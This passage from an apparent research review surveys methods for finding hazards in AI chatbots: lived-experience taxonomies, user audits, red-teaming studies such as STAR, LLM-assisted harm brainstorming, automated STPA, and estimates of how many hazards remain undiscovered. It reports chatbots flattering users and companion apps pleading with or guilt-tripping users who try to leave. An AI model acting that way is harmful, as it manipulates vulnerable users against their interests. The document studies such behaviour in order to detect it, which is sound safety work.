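People who have used a system for months can describe effects that others may miss. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health conditions about the psychological risks of AI chatbots, then developed the results in workshops. Their taxonomy has 19 AI behaviours, 21 negative psychological effects and 15 personal contexts that influence how a behaviour affects someone.

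Separating behaviour, effect and context also makes the hazards easier to test, because a description of a particular behaviour towards a particular kind of user, with its expected effect, is close to a test plan.

People can report only the hazards they have encountered and noticed. Someone who still holds a false belief that a chatbot supported would presumably call the chatbot helpful, so a partner or relative may be better to ask. Experience also gives little warning of hazards that haven't happened yet, such as an attack with a new kind of weapon.

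In scenario writing, people imagine situations beyond their own experience. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) asked 119 residents of EU countries to write stories about how generative AI could affect the news. Some participants made media content, some developed technology and others only followed the news, and the groups brought different perspectives. Unlike in the earlier comparisons between experts and the public, every group had the same task, so the format can't explain these differences, though other differences between the groups could. Writing a story also forces people to decide who does what to whom, which writing a line in a taxonomy does not. But a story can be vivid and still quite unlikely, so somebody has to judge afterwards which stories are worth testing.

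### Users who investigate for themselves

Some users investigate hazards without being asked by a researcher. In 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to select white faces over Black ones. They posted test images, and others repeated the test with their own. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) introduced a name for this kind of investigation and attributed its success to what users know from their own lives and to their freedom to decide what to test. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), small groups of expert auditors often miss serious problems that users find quickly once a system is in use. Some problems arise only in a particular setting, and others look harmful only to people who know that setting.

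Users also divide the work among themselves. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examined tweets from four such cases and found that some people proposed explanations, while others collected examples, supplied context, publicized the problem or took it to someone with the power to act.

This works well for a cropped photograph, because anyone can see what is wrong with it. But conversations with a chatbot are private, and a flattered user has no reason to post them. Users could still audit flattery if they thought of it. Two people who have quarrelled could each describe the quarrel to the same chatbot and compare its answers. If each answer favors the person who asked, they could post the two together as evidence of flattery.

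User audits come after release, when the harm may already have started. Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in a protected setting over days or weeks and report what they did as a result. These tests could run before release, and repeated sessions might reveal habits that a single conversation can't. Schwartz and colleagues also recommend letting members of the public attack systems alongside experts, since ordinary people may try uses that experts don't anticipate.

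### Telling testers where to look

In deliberate attacks of this kind, called red teaming, testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Testers who choose their own targets tend to return to familiar ones. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google DeepMind by giving testers specific instructions. A program combined up to five settings: a rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic that the tester chose, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

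Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these with two earlier collections, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They added conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable, and sorted all the conversations into 20 topics. The table combines some of the topics and shows what percentage of each collection's conversations fell under each one.

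| Topic | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Software and image analysis | 13 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gender and race bias | 4 | 42 | 6 | 3 |
| Crime and other malicious acts | 2 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Passwords and personal data | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 25 |

The STAR testers focused on the areas their instructions specified. The other two groups had more freedom, but their coverage was also uneven, concentrating on malicious acts or personal data. Assigning topics therefore looks like a good way to get testers to cover a chosen area.

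All three groups almost completely ignored advice, the topic of nearly a third of the conversations users flagged. The figures don't show what was wrong with the advice, and some of it may merely have been unhelpful. But a chatbot is most likely to flatter someone about a quarrel when giving advice, and a tester trying to extract a racist joke won't come across that. The instructions can fix this only if it occurs to whoever writes them that advice could go wrong.

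### Matching testers to the harm

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who the testers are. Half of the attacks aimed at a demographic group came from members of that group and half from other people. The success rates of the two halves did not differ significantly.

Group membership made more difference when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 39% overall and 41% each for hate speech and stereotypes. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, so the true figure is probably about 40%. That makes the gap about five points, and it was statistically clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

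The disagreements are more informative than the averages. Members of a group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to contradict something offensive the tester had written. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave a verdict. The researchers kept all three opinions, which preserves the minority view that a majority vote would discard.

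For manipulation, the equivalent of demographic matching might be to have people who have been dependent on a chatbot judge how it replies when users say goodbye. They might recognise pressure in a sentence that looks merely friendly to an engineer. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the STAR results suggest that such people would be more useful as judges than as attackers.

### Which design finds more?

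There is little evidence on which of these designs finds the most AI hazards. The brainstorming experiments come closest to a fair comparison, but they concern ideas in general. *STAR* compared existing collections from projects with different aims, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, so the instructions are only one possible reason for the differences. Saeri and colleagues had no second panel that started from a blank page. The taxonomy from people with lived experience covers psychological harm in more detail than the MIT list, but it was designed as a taxonomy of psychological harm.

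A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take one companion app, recruit 200 people from the same pool and assign them at random to four conditions: a group discussion, writing alone, writing alone and then reading a list, or explaining a failure that has supposedly happened. Everyone would get the same amount of time. Judges who didn't know the conditions would merge duplicates, and testers would then check which hazards the app really has. Repeating this with former users of the app would show whether experience matters more than the question.

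Until someone does this, it seems sensible to have people write private notes on a blank page before they see the list. A list can jog people's memories, but seeing it first may keep them from thinking beyond it. Writing the notes takes a few minutes, and the list can still be used afterwards.

### Cost, and what happens to the answers

Finding the right people takes time and money. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, only 163 of which led to a completed survey. *STAR* paid its 313 participants, but still couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as planned. A field test also needs ethical approval and a way to protect participants, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. A small app company is unlikely to do all this voluntarily before each update.

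Companies can also collect good answers and ignore them. Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most said testing happens after developers have built the product, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a late release. Few had drawn on research with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and varied answers, such as teenagers, shoppers, or people who believe things easily.

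Some testers had little freedom to look for anything new. One tester's team at a social media company divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. An outside expert on a government project had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such lists are useful for checking compliance, but they can miss harms that involve no listed term, such as a chatbot pleading with a lonely user.

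Even experts on the people at risk can misjudge how those people will react to a machine. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists, who recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but the company learned from users that many became impatient or anxious when a chatbot gave them a long one, so it shortened the questionnaires.

The interviewees were recruited through social networks and personal contacts, and five were university researchers, so the study can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere. Two accounts, however, show how an organisation can waste a good test. One team found that it could pause the sensors behind an AI weather system and generate false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the fake reports were entertaining and might work as publicity, but ordered the team to stop when they understood how serious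 the flaw was. In the other account, the boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the attackers should let the defenders win, because it would save a lot of trouble later.

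## Can language models find the hazards people overlook?

A company that can't afford a field test or an international panel can still ask a language model what might go wrong and get an answer in seconds. Several research groups have built tools based on this idea. There is fairly good evidence that these tools help people list more hazards, but much weaker evidence that they find hazards people would otherwise have overlooked. Few studies have checked, and the most ambitious one left such hazards out of its ratings.

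### From one prompt to a tree of harms

The easiest approach is to describe a product to a model and ask it to list harms, but the answers tend to be generic. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) write in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that models asked about AI risks often repeat familiar concerns such as privacy and bias.

Tool designers therefore break the question into steps. AHA! (Buçinca et al., 2023) uses a model to list the people a system could affect and write short stories about how it might harm them. ExploreGen (Herdel et al., 2024) generates possible uses of a technology and the risks of each. RiskRAG, the tool that suggests entries for model cards, retrieves documented risks, so its suggestions are easier to trace to a source but can't include risks that nobody has written down.

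*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that combines retrieval and generation. The tool runs beside the window where a developer writes a prompt, the instructions that turn a general model into, say, an essay tutor. It first compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A warning symbol shows how many reports are close to the prompt.

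The developer can then open a tree of possible harms. The root is a summary of the prompt, from which the model generates uses, then the people affected by each use, then the harms to those people. For the essay tutor, one branch runs from teachers who use it for feedback to students who feel the feedback isn't personal. The developer can edit any branch and have the model redo everything below it.

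### A test with 42 Google employees

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined a filter for toxic comments with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version without the tree, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice with a published list of harms. Finally, without help, they listed harms that an article summariser might cause.

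People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Users of both versions of Farsight had apparently learned something they could use without the tool. A reminder to think about harm can't explain their gains, because the guide was a reminder too.

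At first, most participants began by considering how the model could fail, much as in an FMEA. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the product and for what. Farsight users in particular thought more often about people who never use the system, such as the targets of deepfakes.

This was a promising early result for a tool built on PaLM 2, a now long-outdated model. But the study measured the number of harms much better than their quality. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and the averages did not clearly change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so a change could hardly have shown up in their scores. The last task also came in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts.

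### AI help for a team

Farsight is designed for individual use, but companies often assess products in teams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested AI help in workshops that used either free brainstorming or one of two structured methods.

In the Futures Wheel, a team writes a change in the middle of a page, such as "companion chatbots become mainstream", and asks what happens next. Members put a consequence in the first ring around it only if everyone finds it plausible. They then ask the same question about each consequence to fill a second ring and a third. For example, people might spend their evenings with a chatbot, their friends might then stop inviting them out, and eventually a generation might have nobody to call in an emergency. The method suits slow harms that never make the news, but requiring everyone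 to agree could exclude a hazard that only one member recognises.

In Empathy Mapping, a team chooses a person and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Each team chose one person who was easy to relate to and one who wasn't. A team that followed a lonely user until she was about to log off might write that she hears "please don't leave" and feels guilty.

Govers and colleagues first held five workshops with 28 people to design the tool. An early version added its own ideas every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version, which ran on GPT-4.1, gave hints on request, refined ideas, grouped notes and looked up related incidents.

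Ten more workshops, with 54 people, tested the final version. Teams worked with or without AI help to assess either a companion chatbot or a medical system that helps allocate donor kidneys. The table shows how many entries the teams produced.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
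| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48% more entries, but only 16 of the 79 extra entries were risks. Outside experts rated these teams' risks as more plausible, more likely and more severe, but not more novel.

For the kidney system, AI help added four risks to those identified and left most of the ratings unchanged, but the experts found the risks more specific to that system and the remedies more effective. (The overall increase is 22% in the paper's text but 41% in its table.) Govers and colleagues think a team needs to know a subject well enough to judge and develop the model's suggestions.

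Each combination of product, method and AI help seems to have had only one workshop. If so, the chatbot result compares three teams with three others, and the kidney result compares two with two. One unusually talkative team could account for 16 extra risks, and having more experts rate the risks would not rule that out.

AI help also made participants who assessed the chatbot less anxious and more confident. They were more comfortable recommending the chatbot to friends or family, at 2.74 on a five-point scale compared with 1.97 without AI help. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a team that feels better about a companion app after listing its risks may be less inclined to delay its release.

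Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI tool. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant admitted becoming "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. The risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the tool's were mostly about what the model could do. The tool's focus is a poor fit for companion apps because their least visible harms are social and develop slowly.

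### Simulated stakeholders who recommend others

Zhou and colleagues tried to get less obvious risks from a language model by having it play many roles. Their program starts with five: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. It asks the model, in each role, who else affects the AI system or is affected by it. The program repeats the question for each new role, merges near-duplicates, and stops when no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds.

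The program then links each role to those it recommended. It removes weak links and loops, so that information flows in one direction. In each round, the model receives the risks from the roles that feed into its current role and adds more. The best results came from a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters, such as people who work in security, and a few links between clusters.

Finally, the program ranks each risk by who raised it. It scores roles by betweenness, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest route between two others. Suppose a developer recommends a manager, who recommends a parent, who recommends a teacher. The manager lies on the routes from the developer to the parent and to the teacher. The parent lies on the routes to the teacher from the developer and from the manager. Each scores 2, while the developer and the teacher, at the ends, score 0. A risk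 that both the manager and the parent raise scores 4. The idea is that people who connect separate groups notice problems that neither group sees, but the ranking could also place a hazard that only the teacher knows about near the bottom.

Five experts rated risks for companion chatbots, and Zhou and colleagues converted the novelty scores to a five-point scale. All three network results in this table use the bridging score.

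| Method | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 2.32 |
| Simulated stakeholders without the designed network | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Small-world network, five roles that recommend others | 3.48 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from adding roles. With only the original five roles, the network did about as well as a single prompt. Letting them recommend others added 1.12 points. Ranking by bridges instead of by number of connections added 0.30, and using a small-world network instead of a random one added 0.26. A company could probably get much of the benefit by asking a model who else to consult.

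### Novel compared with what?

These scores can't show that the system found hazards people had missed. Zhou and colleagues started from 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in Govers and colleagues' workshops, so the two studies aren't independent. For each risk, they took the five most similar system outputs and checked by hand whether any meant the same thing. They found a match for 108 risks (44%) and used only those in the evaluation.

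Every rated risk was therefore one that a practitioner had already named. If the system had found a serious hazard that all 45 practitioners overlooked, that hazard would have had no match and no rating. The score of 3.48 means the system prioritized some of the practitioners' less obvious ideas. No system's output matched 136 of the practitioners' risks, although checking more than five candidates for each might have produced more matches.

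A high novelty score also did not always mean that a risk was new. The top score, 5 out of 5, went to a risk raised by the simulated parent, that users might develop "an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot". This risk is less obvious than a server crash, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described it, and the MIT repository has a subdomain for it.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the system's list helps people think of more risks. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report listing risks from the practitioners, and six read one listing the same number of risks from the system. All 11 teams then used the Futures Wheel.

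Teams with the system's list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups put an average of 5.2 in the first ring, so the whole difference came from later consequences. Teams with the list named more than twice as many social, economic and environmental risks (5.6 vs. 2.4), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 vs. 1.5).

This is better evidence than the novelty scores, because people produced the new risks. But with so few teams, two very productive ones could account for the gap, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Nobody rated the risks for quality, and no team worked without a list. The practitioners' list included fragments such as "possibilities of scams", while the system's list described in full sentences what might happen to whom. Clearer writing alone might have helped teams imagine what came next.

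The system's list included system-driven manipulation, with a warning that some responses might "subtly guide users' choices without them noticing". The practitioners' list had a similar concern, that a chatbot could deceive people by pretending to care. Neither list, as printed in the paper, covers what the chatbot says when a user tries to leave. A tester would still have to work out which responses might guide which choices, and when.

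### Models that carry out STPA and HAZOP

Structured methods involve a lot of repetitive work that language models could take over. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only 20 control actions could need 80 entries for unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to explain them. In their method, engineers define the losses and draw the control diagram, then GPT-4o drafts the rest for the engineers to check.

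This division of labour saves time on the most tedious work. But if the engineers leave users' wellbeing off their list of losses, the model would have to check the list for omissions as well as work from it.

Early tests found many errors in hazard analyses drafted by language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4, and a 2025 study of HAZOP in which only 19 to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. Newer models would probably do better.

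The choice of model also matters a lot. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had models from five vendors apply STPA to a car's emergency brakes, a drug pump and a drone's landing system. Their program creates an empty slot for every type of unsafe action, so that no model can skip one. Even so, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, a gap that a company using only GPT-4o would have had no way of knowing about.

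The longer list isn't necessarily better, because Tetteh and colleagues counted entries and searched them for keywords without checking whether they were correct. They also had the tool analyse itself, and looked for eight safeguards in the results, such as keeping a log of what the model was asked. A pair of stronger models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three. They conclude that the model's ability is the limit, but the weaker pair covered six in one run without any safety instructions, so the prompt and chance seem to matter too.

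### When people stop looking

A language model's draft can make an analysis worse even if everything in it is correct, because the people checking it may stop looking for anything else. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Omission is the bigger danger in hazard identification, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry but not a missing one.

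Siddique suggests several reasons why this might happen. The draft's categories shape which hazards engineers think of. Searching for missing hazards has no clear end, unlike checking the ones already listed. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt it, since the model was presumably trained on far more hazard analyses than the engineer has read. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

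Siddique illustrates the possible effect with invented numbers, in which an engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and a model alone 65%. If the engineer reviews the model's draft, Siddique multiplies the engineer's 85% chance of finding a hazard the model missed by 0.8 for narrower thinking, 0.3 for the effort left after checking, and 0.7 for self-doubt, which reduces it to about 14%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.14, or 70%. If the engineer works first and the model then suggests additions, they find about 90%.

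The schedule matters as much as the order. Siddique assumes that managers cut the time by 40% when the draft comes first, which lowers the result to 68%, but assumes no cut when the engineer goes first. With the same cut, the engineer alone would find 51% and the pair about 67%, so working first would no longer help. None of these values comes from measurements of real engineers, so the calculation is useful mainly as a warning that a company can lose the benefit of a good procedure by allowing less time for it.

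Automation bias may also be weaker among professionals than the theory assumes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four others. It notes that many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. When experts did work similar to their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. However, those studies mostly tested whether people accept a recommendation, and an expert who readily rejects a bad entry may still overlook a missing one.

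Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Several participants in Govers and colleagues' study worked this way without being told to. One said that nobody on the team wanted to use the AI tool until they had come up with their own ideas.

### Gaps in what models have read

Language models learn from text, so they may rarely suggest a hazard that few people have written about. This is clearest in tools that look up past cases. Farsight bases its warning symbol on the number of similar news reports, so a prompt for a product unlike anything in the news gets no warning. RiskRAG draws on model cards, where developers seldom mention fraud.

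Aviation has a similar problem, although its records are much better. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that generates accident scenarios from voluntary safety reports. According to the paper, such reports favour hazards that someone noticed and survived, and underrepresent catastrophes. The paper also measures a scenario's realism by its similarity to past events. This helps to remove nonsense, but it would also give a low score to a plausible accident of a kind that has never happened.

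However, models are trained on much more than incident reports, including novels and advice columns full of people who make a partner feel guilty for leaving. A model could in principle apply this pattern to companion apps and predict that they would plead with users to stay, before any researcher had documented it. To test this, researchers could take a model whose training data ends before the 2025 audit, ask it what could go wrong with companion apps, and count how often it describes the farewell tactics. A newer model might just repeat the audit from its training data. None of the studies here ran such a test, so it is unclear how far models can go beyond the hazards that people have already published.

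### Can a simulated parent replace a parent?

Asking a language model to play a parent costs almost nothing and can be done before every update. But if the same model also plays a nurse and a regulator, all three roles have the same gaps in knowledge. Fifty roles played by one model are therefore much less varied than 50 people, even if their answers sound different.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulated stakeholders lack lived experience, and that they may caricature people from marginalised groups because models learn stereotypes from their training data. They advise companies to use the system only to prepare for discussions with real people, and say that its output must not go to auditors or regulators as evidence of what stakeholders think.

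They didn't compare the simulated parent, patients, or clinicians with real ones. Their practitioners were mostly young and highly educated, and the 40 chatbot users received lists of risks but did not check whether the simulated users resembled them. Researchers could easily make a direct comparison by asking 50 parents of teenagers who use companion apps what worries them, asking a model to answer as 50 such parents, and seeing which worries appear on only one list.

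Until someone does that, simulated stakeholders are more useful for deciding whom to invite than for replacing those people. A model that suggests talking to parents is helpful even if its prediction of what they would say is wrong. Some knowledge also isn't written down anywhere. A model playing a Cumbrian hill farmer in 1986 could have warned the scientists about their fences only if someone had already written about how hill sheep behave when fenced in.

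## Can a group tell how much it has missed?

A company that collects hazards from engineers, users and language models must eventually decide when its list is long enough. Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging whether a list is complete by looking at it, even when they know the subject well. Statisticians can use the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many hazards are missing, but the estimate leaves out any hazard that none of the people making the lists could have found.

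### The car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers first published in 1978. They gave students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group saw the full diagram, and two others saw versions with three branches missing. All the groups' instructions included a warning that the diagram probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

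The students with the full diagram attributed a total of 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism), and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14%. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics.

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | What it should have been |
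|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", whereas students with the same diagram moved only 16%. Slovic and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students is therefore a little unfair. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing probability.

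In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. If hazard lists work the same way, leaving manipulation off a companion app's list would make the whole app look safer.

People are also too sure of their estimates in general. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues summarise, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, but 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside those ranges. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

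### What people put under "other"

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation for such errors. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s(H) is the support someone can think of for the hypothesis and s(A) is the support for the alternative.

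Suppose a team is estimating the chance that the next serious complaint about its companion app will concern a hazard that isn't on its list. The listed hazards have a support of 9 and "something else" has a support of 1, so the team puts the chance at 10%. Then somebody rephrases "something else" as "lost sleep, lost friendships or something else". If each example adds 1, the support for this option rises to 3 and its judged probability rises to 3/12, or 25%, although nothing about the app has changed.

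Naming the parts of a category in this way is called unpacking. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, give the example of a criminal trial. People thought "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" was more likely than the trial not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because they had forgotten about hung juries. According to *Support Theory*, the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. But the car experiment asked for a frequency, the number of failures out of 100, and the errors were still large.

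Later experiments found that unpacking a category doesn't always raise its judged probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", apparently because they thought about the three named diseases instead of more common fatal ones. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also found that people's estimates for all the parts sometimes added up to less than 100%.

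The choice of examples therefore matters. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that varied examples led to higher estimates than similar ones. For example, travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" should seem likelier than travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". On a hazard form, the line "crashes, slow replies or anything else" might draw attention away from manipulation, and could be worse than just "other".

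The result of the car experiment has several possible explanations. The students might have reasonably assumed that the diagram left out nothing important. They might have counted a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by treating a faulty starter as a battery problem. Or the missing causes might not have come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They found no sign that trust in the diagram contributed. Ambiguous categories made the error worse, and failure to think of the missing causes was a broad problem. A team can reduce the ambiguity by writing clearer headings, but that won't make its members think of hazards that have never occurred to them.

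### How many reviewers are enough?

Usability researchers, who look for flaws that make software hard to use, have tried to replace this kind of intuition with a formula. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding a particular problem, and reviewers work independently, the probability that all n miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to 11 studies and found an average p of 0.31. At that rate, five reviewers find 84% of the problems. But if p is 0.05, five reviewers find only 23%, and it takes 36 to reach 84%.

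Unfortunately, p varies a lot. For one telephone banking system, the average reviewer without usability training found 22% of the known problems, the average usability specialist found 41%, and the average specialist who also knew that kind of system found 60%. Nielsen and Landauer also report that reviewers had much more trouble noticing missing features in a paper design than in a working prototype.

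For AI hazards, p, the chance that a reviewer finds a given hazard, may depend mostly on what the reviewer happens to do. On the five companion apps that pressured departing users, a reviewer who typed one goodbye would have had about a 37% chance of seeing a manipulative reply, but even a skilled reviewer who just closed the window would have had no chance of seeing one.

An average p can also mislead when some hazards are much harder to find than others. Suppose that half of a product's hazards have a p of 0.57 and the other half a p of 0.05. The average is 0.31, so the formula predicts that five reviewers will find 84% of the hazards, but they will find nearly all of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, or 61% altogether. With 15 reviewers, the formula predicts 99.6%, but they will find 77%. Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ, but thought a single average was accurate enough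 for practical purposes. That may be true for problems like confusing menus, but it is a risky assumption for hazards, because the ones that are hard to find may be the ones that matter.

The formula can estimate the total number of problems as well as the share found, because the rate at which new problems turn up suggests how many are left. Nielsen and Landauer found that these estimates were very unstable with two or three reviewers. The standard deviation of the estimates was 21% of the number of problems observed with four reviewers, and 5% with ten. The formula also slightly underestimated the total for most of the products, so even a stable estimate can be wrong. For a calendar program, it estimated 39 problems when testers had already found 40.

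### Fish in a lake

A related method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 75% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 75% of all the fish.

Two teams that look for hazards separately can do the same. Suppose the first team finds 30 hazards and the second finds 24, of which 18 were also on the first team's list. The first team found 75% of the second team's hazards, so the estimated total is 30 / 0.75 (usually written 30 × 24 / 18), or 40. Together the teams found 36 different hazards, so an estimated four are still unfound.

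Nielsen and Landauer's usability formula gives nearly the same answer. One team finds 27 hazards on average, and two teams together find 36. In the formula, p is the average share of all hazards that one team finds, which here is 2 − 36/27, or 2/3. The estimated total is 27 / (2/3), or 40.5. Both methods use the overlap between teams to estimate how much they have covered.

Now suppose the product has another 20 hazards that neither team can see, perhaps because both teams consist of engineers who have never used a companion app when they were lonely. They still find 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60. The teams think they have found 90% of the hazards and missed four, when they have found 60% and missed 24.

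The calculation works only if one team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other team found it. Similar teams violate this assumption even when they have some chance of finding every hazard. If each team had a one in ten chance of finding each of the 20 difficult hazards, it would typically find two of them. The two teams would rarely find the same ones, so the estimate would rise to about 46, still well short of 60.

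Agreement between similar teams is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. Two teams from the same company may agree because they have found nearly everything, or because they have the same training and the same idea of what the product is for, and the overlap would look the same either way.

Engineers face a similar problem with backup systems. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but Slovic and colleagues note that the cables controlling them ran close together. A single fire damaged all five. Anyone who treated the five systems as independent would have greatly overestimated the plant's safety, and a sixth system with cables in the same place would not have helped much.

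Teams can also overlap too little. If one team looks mainly at privacy and the other mainly at manipulation, they might find 30 and 24 hazards with only two in common. The estimated total would then be 360, which is probably far too high. Overestimating is less dangerous than underestimating because it encourages people to keep looking, but the estimate is still unreliable.

### Tests on software

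Software engineers have studied capture-recapture for decades. Reviewers separately list the faults they find in a program or design, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many faults remain. Software is a good setting for testing the method because researchers can plant a known number of faults and compare it with the estimate.

Capture-recapture has given mixed results in software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, write that its estimates of remaining faults are too low because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction factor based on experience. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, then tested a correction of this kind on C programs,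 again with better results.

Such corrections work only if the next inspection resembles earlier ones. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting estimates by the size of the errors in other inspections. It found theoretical limitations in this intuitive approach, which the data confirmed. A company that knows it usually misses a fifth of the faults in its payment software has little reason to expect to miss the same fraction in a new kind of chatbot.

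The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommend Mh-JK, a version of the method that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. It relies heavily on faults that only one reviewer noticed, since a large number of these suggests that there are more to find. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, it estimates the total by multiplying the number of such faults by (k − 1)/k and adding the result to the number of faults already found.

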